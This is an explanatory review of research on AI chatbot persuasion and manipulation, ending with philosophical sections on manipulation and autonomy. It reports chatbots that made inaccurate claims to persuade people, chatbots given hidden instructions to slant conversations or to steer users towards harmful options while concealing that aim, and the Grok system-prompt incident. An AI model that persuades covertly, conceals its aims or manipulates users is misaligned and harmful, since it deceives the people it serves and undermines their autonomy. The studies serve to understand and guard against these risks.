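Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to find and check 466,769 factual claims in the conversations. On a sample of messages, the AI's ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

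The number of claims is probably the link. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts led it to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. A model that has to produce so many facts may run out of well-established ones, though the study didn't test this explanation.

The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. Telling one model to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from the models that learned to imitate persuasive conversations, which became about 5 percentage points more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Developers may therefore be able to improve a model's accuracy without reducing its persuasiveness.

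Combining the most effective methods produced an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

The errors may also be more common on one political side. Scientific American reports that in a related study of voters, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made many more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. The same study found that chatbots were less persuasive when they didn't use evidence.

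### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. It measured attitudes in much the same way but randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI or a human, without telling them which. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

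The human persuaders came from four groups. The first were ordinary online workers, and the second had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political positions that everyone would argue for and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best could win £1,000. The fourth group worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

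| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the online workers, tournament winners or debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Forty-three of the debaters were then coached over two four-hour sessions, in which they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and looked up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the increase of about one point in their persuasive effect could be due to chance.

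The debaters' main disadvantage was speed. They took 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In one experiment, the researchers delayed some of the AI systems' replies by about as long as a debater took and limited them to a similar length. These restricted systems were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones and no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

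Because the researchers assigned the restriction at random, we can be fairly confident that it caused the drop. The restriction changed both speed and length, so we don't know how much each contributed. It also cut the average number of factual claims from 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in each group's persuasiveness. This supports the earlier study's explanation, but it is a correlation, and longer replies can also answer more objections or explain a point more clearly.

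In another experiment, AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. These sums are small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond to a request for a large or regular donation.

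Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation might still matter just before a vote, but it would rarely change someone's opinion permanently.

The contest also took place between strangers and entirely in writing, which favours fast writers. A friend or family doctor may persuade people in ways that no debater could.

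### Arguing back

Users also affect how persuasive a conversation is, because raising objections gives them reasons to keep their opinion. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments he ran with a colleague to test whether people raise fewer objections when they think they are talking with an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with a chatbot and others that they were talking with another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the opinion the participant first gave.

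People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Both groups faced the same kind of opponent, so better arguments or faster replies can't explain the difference. Tomaino attributes it to people seeing little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance or that it couldn't really hold one.

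The experiments show that the belief changed both behaviour and opinions. They provide weaker evidence that arguing less caused the change in opinion, because the researchers didn't control how much people argued. People may also find it less embarrassing to give way to a machine. According to the magazine Reason, researchers suggested this explanation in an earlier debate study, in which people agreed more with opponents they took to be AI. But participants in that study had to guess whether their opponent was an AI, and some may have guessed that it was because its arguments were so good.

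An AI label doesn't always affect persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% among 2,190 people who believed one. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes later work in which such conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised the AI. The difference may arise because evidence about a conspiracy can persuade people whoever presents it, whereas choosing a time to exercise depends more on preference.

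Tomaino's result also suggests another interpretation of the contest with the debaters. People rated the slower AI as more human than the unrestricted one. If they argued with it more for that reason, making fewer claims may not fully explain why it was less persuasive. A future experiment could help separate the two explanations by asking participants what they thought they were talking to and counting their objections.

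### Questions and assertions

Lawyers and teachers often try to lead people to a conclusion by asking questions. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with AI in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. They had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive subjects were logically valid. Some got an explanation from an AI that was always right, some got the relevant information as a question, and some got no help.

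Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of a statement that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing. The AI's question is whether one aggressive player shows that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive. People who got questions spotted flawed logic better than the other two groups. They also became keener to check information elsewhere, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

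These questions helped people evaluate an argument, which isn't the same as persuading them to accept it. A question that points to a gap in the reasoning might even make people harder to persuade.

More recent studies don't suggest that questions persuade better. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK took part in an experiment about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Three of the four groups talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, and the fourth recorded their own views. GPT-4o was instructed to hold one position, the opposite position or no particular position, but was not asked to persuade.

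On an 11-point scale, the model given the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that view, compared with the group that only recorded their views. The model given the opposite view moved people by 0.38 points. Even the model with no assigned view moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify the techniques in each conversation. GPT-4o more often asked questions that took a premise for granted when it argued that feminism had gone too far, the less persuasive position. It offered outside evidence in 88% of those conversations, compared with 98% when it argued the other side, and changed the subject at least about twice as often.

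This doesn't show that questions weakened GPT-4o's case, because the researchers randomly assigned the positions but not the techniques. GPT-4o may have asked more questions because it had fewer arguments for that side. Frantzi and colleagues also found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, although people felt more positive about sycophantic conversations. But only about one conversation in ten lacked sycophancy, and the margin of error is wide enough that the study could have missed an effect of nearly half a point, which would be larger than the effect of the "too far" position.

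A smaller study, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), found that a more persuasive chatbot asked fewer questions. Twenty-four people each had four conversations in virtual reality with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer how they felt and adapt its tone. The researchers didn't tell participants about this until halfway through the session, so the early conversations combined open persuasion with a hidden way of improving it.

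Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensing data and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole study, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. On average, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it had the data, and 92% when it didn't.

Wei and colleagues assigned the order of the conversations with and without sensing, so their study provides experimental evidence that the sensing and the instructions together made the chatbot more persuasive. They didn't assign the number of questions, so the chatbot may have persuaded people through more assertions, a better tone or more suitable arguments.

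Other comparisons between humans and AI have the same limitation. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that the AI was more persuasive than human persuaders, although the humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person. The AI also wrote four times as many sentences, gave more practical advice and agreed with people more often.

The best experimental evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, which randomly assigned instructions to models. One instruction was to draw out the user's views and listen before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing. Models given this instruction were less persuasive than models given no particular strategy. This suggests that asking first is a poor use of a short conversation with an AI, perhaps because it leaves less room for facts. The result doesn't settle whether "Doesn't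 this policy hurt renters?" persuades better than "This policy hurts renters", because none of these studies varied the form while keeping the argument the same.

Questions may also influence people in ways that tests of persuasion don't measure. Loftus's question about the barn planted a false detail because it mentioned the barn without arguing that there was one. A chatbot could fail to change a user's mind about a policy and still leave them with a false belief about how many people the policy affects.

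### Can listeners inspect the reasons?

Some people see the importance of facts in these experiments as good news. If a chatbot gives its reasons openly, listeners can examine them, look for counterarguments and refuse to change their minds. Those who do change their minds have a reason they can state and defend, which fits autonomy better than a change caused by a hidden mood sensor. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that it is good that these models can persuade, and that people tend to adjust their views in response to new evidence. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs is a good example of what open argument can achieve.

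However, people may have no practical way to examine so many reasons. The unrestricted AI in the contest with debaters made about 37 factual claims per conversation. At two minutes each, checking them all would take over an hour, while the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants seemed largely unable to tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

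Asking the chatbot to justify itself may add to the problem. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG used GPT-4 to decide which clothing brand a fictional company should invest in. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that when they questioned its suggestions, it sometimes responded with large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested, which could leave them with more claims to check.

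People seem better at judging logic than facts. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 589 people, found that deceptive explanations from an AI were more persuasive than honest ones, but that people found them less credible when the logic was invalid. This makes sense, because people can spot a bad inference from the argument alone but need outside knowledge to spot a false statistic. The questions that Danry and colleagues tested could therefore help people spot bad inferences, but would do less to help them spot false statistics.

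Holding AI to a standard that human persuaders don't meet would be unfair. Political campaigns also make selective and false claims, and few voters check them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. We also accept many claims from doctors and teachers without checking them, which can be reasonable when we have grounds to think that they are usually right and that someone would correct them if they weren't. A user who knows nothing about a chatbot's accuracy, or about who told it which side to take, doesn't have those grounds.

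Openness alone is therefore not enough for users to check a chatbot's reasons. If people are told that a chatbot aims to persuade them, they might be on guard, but they still wouldn't know which of its 37 claims are false. Making fewer claims would help more. When the researchers slowed the AI down, it made about 12 claims per conversation and still persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did. A chatbot could argue at that pace and give a source for each claim, although a user in a hurry might not open any of the sources.

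## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar answer to a question about another player's salary.

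xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt. SpaceDaily reports that the company promised to make these prompts public, change how it reviews edits to them and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

A single edit had changed what Grok told people all over the social network X. Users noticed quickly because Grok brought up South Africa in response to unrelated posts, such as ones about baseball. It would be more worrying if a chatbot brought up a political idea only where it fit, so that nobody noticed. Experiments on open persuasion can't show how well this would work, because the researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it.

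In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by giving people a chatbot to use for their own purposes.

### The set-up

The researchers built a chatbot service that looked and worked much like ChatGPT. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to the service and come to trust it.

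In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for eight weeks. The control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The covert group of 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The remaining 632 used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey. Participants in all groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

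The chatbot had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects like jobs, taxes or automation. It could then add a sentence or two for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. If no opening came up, it was to leave UBI out. A second model checked whether each mention sounded natural. If it judged a mention in the last paragraph of a reply to be forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

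Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. Few American politicians talk about it, so many voters have no settled opinion. It is also relevant to many everyday questions about money and work, and AI companies have a plausible motive to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

### How often the topic came up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see UBI mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. All three groups saw these additions, but only the covert group's chatbot had instructions to use them as openings.

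By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. The average was 3.0 such conversations for people whose chatbot argued for UBI and 1.8 for those whose chatbot argued against it. Excluding people who had none, the averages work out to about 4.6 and 3.2.

People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and UBI came up in 3.4% of them. Forty percent of the group never saw the topic, though only about 10% would have missed it if every conversation had been equally likely to include it. The conversations that included UBI were evidently concentrated among people who often asked about money or work.

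Other political subjects would have offered even fewer openings. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. People who use commercial chatbots don't seem to discuss politics much either. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that about half a percent of American conversations with Claude were about politics, close to the share about home furnishing. Velez and colleagues cite a broader count by Anthropic, in which 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

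### Covert against open persuasion

In the final survey, before and after a short conversation with a chatbot, people answered three questions about UBI, such as whether they supported payments of $1,500 a month. The chatbot argued against each person's view of UBI in the third group and talked about autumn with the other two groups.

The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the yes-or-no measure, the researchers counted support for the $1,500 payment as a yes and any other answer as a no.

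| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All three questions, in SDs | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| All three questions, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes-or-no measure, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, which may have had no effect at all. The lower end of the interval for covert persuasion is just below zero before rounding, and the result is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the intended direction. They detected no effect in any of the weekly surveys during the eight weeks. Judging by the upper end of the interval, the effect of covert persuasion is unlikely to be more than about a fifth of the open conversation's.

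The timing of the questions favours the open conversation, because people answered them straight after it, whereas some of the covert group had last seen UBI mentioned weeks earlier. We don't know how long the open effect lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. If the open effect faded as much in a month as the effect of the GPT-4o conversations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied, it would fall to about 0.14 SD, still four times the covert effect.

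The covert effect may have faded too. It was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week. The researchers warn against reading these differences as causal, since people who discussed money just before the survey may differ from everyone else.

### Rare opportunities or weak messages?

Velez and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to how rarely the chatbot had a chance to persuade anyone. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had already separated persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. An ordinary persuasion experiment guarantees that people receive the message, but everyday chatbot use doesn't.

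If covert persuasion had no effect on the 40% of people who never saw UBI mentioned, the whole average effect of 0.034 SD must come from the other 60%, or about 0.06 SD per exposed person. The study's own estimate counts people as exposed only if a reply clearly argued the assigned side, since a reply could mention UBI without doing so. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who got such an argument by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD per exposed person (0.000 to 0.136).

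This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The fact that UBI rarely came up therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The rest must come mainly from what happened when UBI did come up, along with any fading of the effect.

In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. This left the covert chatbot little room for the facts and evidence that seem to make a single conversation persuasive. The user had also come for something else, such as help with a budget, and could ignore a remark about UBI.

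The arguments against UBI were even weaker, since they often began by acknowledging its benefits. They moved people by 0.022 SD, compared with 0.057 SD for the arguments in favour. The open conversation, by contrast, moved supporters of UBI more than opponents. This suggests that the covert chatbot made a poor case to supporters, rather than that they were unusually stubborn, although this analysis was unplanned.

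To test whether more exposure would have persuaded people more, the researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot to argue its side. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 conversations in which the chatbot did so, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. However, the difference in exposure was only about one conversation. The covert group as a whole averaged 1.2 such conversations and moved 0.034 SD, so one more might add about 0.03 SD, which is too little for this test to detect. The result also doesn't show what effect ten or twenty more conversations would have.

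### Sending people to the topic

The chatbot's models could persuade people when the conversation was about the right subject. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a single open conversation about universal basic income shifted participants' views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

An earlier test on the same service is more revealing because the chatbot's aim was also hidden. In July, before the UBI experiment began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half the participants, the researchers had told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, play down the harms and never reveal this instruction. It gave the other half a balanced account.

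People who talked with the slanted chatbot moved 0.168 SD towards its position (0.095 to 0.240), about five times the effect of the covert mentions of UBI. This ratio is rough because the topics and comparison groups differ. Still, the result shows that a chatbot can persuade people while hiding its aim. The slanted chatbot could keep arguing for its position as long as people discussed social media, and everyone had a reason to discuss it.

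The effect was strongest on beliefs about harm. People became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people or that scientists consider social media harmful, but no more likely to agree that it helps people stay in touch with friends and family. The slant seems to have worked partly by changing what people thought the evidence showed, which is harder for a user to notice than an argument. The overall effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

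### The cost of pushing harder

A company could try to make up for the lack of openings by having its chatbot raise politics more often or argue at greater length. Velez and colleagues think users would notice and leave. In their final survey, the covert group rated the chatbot slightly higher than the control group did for seeming biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The covert group was also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

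These differences are small and only just statistically significant. Some people noticed something, but the differences don't show that many worked out what the chatbot was doing. The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. But everyone was paid to keep chatting, so message counts are a poor guide to whether ordinary customers would have left.

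The open conversation was far more conspicuous than the covert mentions, raising ratings of how much the chatbot was trying to persuade by 1.55 SD, against 0.13. This fits the researchers' conclusion that persuasion by hidden instructions is unlikely to be both effective and unnoticed. But they tested only the two extremes, a passing remark and a full argument. The social media test lies in between, but they didn't ask about bias until September, so we don't know whether people noticed the slant in July.

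The result agrees with what other observers had seen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that chatbots persuade people very well in studies but that there is no evidence they do so outside them. That absence alone would be weak evidence about covert persuasion, which is supposed to leave few traces. The field experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers knew who had received the hidden arguments.

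### Hidden aims in a decision task

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects from chatbots with hidden aims. The experiment involved 233 people and three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help the user. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

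Each person worked through three imaginary situations, either financial or emotional. The financial ones were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a website for buying clothes. The emotional ones were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Every situation had four options, one good and three harmful. A shopper might choose between a suitable product, a likely scam, one over budget and one with a costly subscription. Someone who had fallen out with a friend might deal with the problem, avoid it, vent or blame themselves.

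People rated the options, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The table shows how often their top choice changed for the worse or the better.

| Chatbot | Financial: worse | Financial: better | Emotional: worse | Emotional: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

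The hidden aim raised the share of changes for the worse by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, without explaining the difference.) The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these shares, so a company could get this result without expertise in psychology. Most people found all three chatbots helpful. Among those who used the chatbot with the list of tactics, 29% of people discussing financial decisions mentioned signs of influence when asked for their general impressions, compared with about 10% of people discussing emotional ones.

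A change "for the worse" includes switching from one harmful option to another, so not everyone counted gave up a good choice. The neutral chatbot also helped people find the best option, and no group decided without a chatbot. The gap between the groups therefore combines persuasion towards harmful options by a chatbot with a hidden aim and the loss of honest help, which also matters to users.

A fixed task like this differs from everyday use in several ways that make persuasion easier. Every conversation was about the decision, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. People had only just read about the four unbranded options, so they had no earlier opinion to defend. They couldn't look up reviews or ask a friend. They had nothing to lose, because the money and the quarrels were imaginary. They also gave their final ratings straight after the conversation. In the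 field experiment, the chatbot had to work its arguments into conversations about other things and argue against a view that people already held.

For some decisions, though, the fixed task is a fair model of real life. A person who asks a chatbot which fitness tracker to buy has already given it an opportunity to persuade them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested such a case by having 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, people chose one 22.4% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, they chose one 61.2% of the time.

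When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, the figure fell to 40.7%. Hiding the aim removed about half of the effect above chance, which supports the idea that subtle persuasion is weaker. But the remaining effect was large, and only 14.6% of these users reported noticing any bias. The stakes were low, since most people later gave up their book for a dollar. A biased recommendation for a pension or a medicine could do much more damage, although people might check it more carefully.

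These experiments suggest that covert persuasion depends heavily on who brings up the subject. A company that wants to influence votes has to wait for political conversations or start them, but one that wants to sell something can just wait for customers to ask.

### Other topics, stronger pressure and vulnerable users

The field experiment tested one instruction on one topic. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues, where people's minds are harder to change. That is plausible for politics but may not hold for other topics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations with people in Britain, the United States and India. They compared its effects with those of written cards that leaned the same way. Gemini was generally more persuasive than the cards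 on public policy and investments, but the results for health supplements were mixed. In one version of the health task, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view that people already leaned towards. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a finding about American voters may not apply in other countries.

A determined company could also use a stronger slant than the one in the field experiment. It could train the model to be persuasive instead of relying on an instruction, or have it draw on biased sources whenever users searched the web. A chatbot that favoured one party across many subjects would have far more chances to persuade users than one that promoted a single policy, but it would also leave more evidence for outsiders to find.

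An effect of one percentage point, the best estimate, could decide a close election if it reached enough people, though the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimate doesn't translate directly into votes, because the researchers had the chatbot argue against whatever each person already believed, while a company would presumably push everyone in the same direction.

The covert chatbot gave people reasons and didn't use emotional pressure. It never said it would be disappointed in someone who opposed UBI, as a companion app might. People had also used it for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and someone who has confided in a companion app daily for a year may respond differently to its opinions. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, explicit instructions to use tactics such as guilt and fear raised the share of replies containing them from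 8.8% to 30.3%, but didn't make Gemini significantly more persuasive. This suggests that pressure doesn't always work, at least from a chatbot people have just started using.

Researchers know least about the people who may be most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness because the experiment could have distressed them. Participants with lower self-esteem seemed more likely to make harmful financial choices, but this could be a chance finding because the study examined more than twenty characteristics. Participants in the field experiment were registered voters who voted more often than average. The covert effect was larger among those who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 SD against 0.021), though that difference could also be due to chance. A lonely or unwell person who relies on one chatbot for advice may also ask it about the kind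 of decision on which participants in these experiments were most easily influenced.

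## When influence in a conversation undermines autonomy

We can't judge whether an influence was wrong from the size of its effect. Eight weeks of hidden remarks about universal basic income barely changed anyone's mind, while the open conversation changed people's views about ten times as much. Yet a participant might reasonably object more to the hidden remarks. To explain that objection, we need a theory of what makes an influence manipulative and a theory of what makes a belief or choice a person's own, and philosophers disagree about both.

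### What makes an influence manipulative?

Robert Noggle, in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), imagines that Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. Irving might then exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People ordinarily call all of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

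One answer is that manipulation is hidden. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits the remarks about basic income and also explains why people worry about online services, which can learn a lot about their users while hiding their own methods. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three writers, argues that such influence can cost people money, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy.

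Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation happens in plain view. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her how frightened he and her mother will be if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt, even though she may know exactly what he is doing.

Mike doesn't hide his intention, and neither does a teenager who nags for a new phone, so the definition would still exclude them even if only the manipulator's intention had to be hidden. Klenk also thinks the definition depends too much on the victim. It implies that a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride hasn't manipulated her if she sees through it, however hard he tried. Susser and colleagues can answer that he still attempted to manipulate her and can be blamed for that, but this answer doesn't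 cover Mike, who succeeded without hiding anything.

According to Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), the dominant view is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the other person's ability to reason. Subliminal advertisements would do this if they worked. But Tonya keeps thinking throughout Irving's efforts, so if bypassing reason means avoiding it completely, none of his tactics qualifies. If it means using anything other than reasons, the definition is too broad, since it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for an interview. Some philosophers reply that manipulators make people's reasoning worse instead of bypassing it. This covers more of Irving's tactics but requires some agreement about which reasons people ought to respond to.

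Other philosophers define manipulation as tricking someone into a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. Shakespeare's Iago does both to Othello. On this view, Mike tricks Janice if her guilt is out of proportion. But a parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging may not have been tricked. Nagging fits better with the theory that manipulation is pressure, which makes refusing unpleasant without amounting to coercion. A doctor uses such pressure if she lets a patient see that she will be upset unless he takes a drug.

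Pressure alone can't define manipulation either, because some people manipulate through trickery without applying pressure. Several philosophers therefore count an influence as manipulation if it involves either trickery or pressure. This definition fits the examples well but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. Noggle proposes that both work by causing mistakes, since someone who gives in to manipulative pressure acts against their own better judgement. But the nagged parent may not have made a mistake, if an evening's peace really was worth the price of a phone.

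Klenk looks at the manipulator's attitude instead. He says people manipulate when they want someone to do, think or feel something and choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. He first called this carelessness, but now calls it indifference because, as he writes in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word suggested lazy people instead of clever schemers. The definition covers Iago and the nagging teenager. Mike is a harder case than Klenk allows, because Mike believes that Janice ought to feel guilty and may be offering his fear as a genuine reason to stay at home.

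The obvious objection to Klenk is that his definition of manipulation is too broad, since it includes a lot of ordinary parenting. For example, a father who makes a game of putting on a coat wants his small child to wear it and doesn't mind whether she learns why. Klenk accepts that such cases are manipulation but suspects that they are often permissible. The drawback is that calling something manipulation no longer shows that it is wrong.

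His approach does have an advantage for software that nobody designed to manipulate. A program that tests different messages and keeps the ones that make people stay longest may end up using guilt trips that nobody intended. Noggle considers, as one option, calling such a program manipulative because its designers didn't take enough care to prevent this. That would apply to a companion app that learned to plead with users because pleading kept them talking.

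### What makes a belief or choice one's own?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. One drug addict may wish his craving didn't move him to act, while another is glad to have it. Only the reluctant addict acts against his own will. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's motives and either accept them or try to change them. By this standard, a user who keeps talking to a companion app out of guilt, but wishes guilt didn't motivate him, isn't acting autonomously.

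An implanted false memory is a hard case for this theory. The shop witness who comes to remember a gun would endorse both the memory and his wish to tell the court the truth. Reflecting harder won't help him, because he would be relying on the false memory as he reflects.

Dworkin tried to solve a related problem by requiring that a person's reflection also be free of manipulation and similar interference. This requirement helps only if we already know which influences count as interference, so it depends on resolving the dispute about manipulation.

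John Christman, another American philosopher, argued in 1991 that autonomy also depends on how people came to have their desires. Roughly, a desire is someone's own if they didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it. They must also be able to think about that process clearly and without deceiving themselves. Christman was writing about desires, but we can apply the same test to memories. If the witness learned that his memory of the gun came from the interviewer's question, he would presumably disown it.

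This gives the right answer about the witness, but he would also disown an error caused by poor light in the shop, even though nobody had manipulated him. A supporter of Christman could accept that bad luck sometimes leaves people with beliefs that aren't fully their own. Or we could say that the light only left him misinformed, while the interviewer also interfered with his judgement. People can also reject a process for poor reasons. Someone who gave up a conspiracy theory after hearing good evidence might be annoyed to learn that the evidence came from a chatbot, but their annoyance wouldn't make the evidence any worse.

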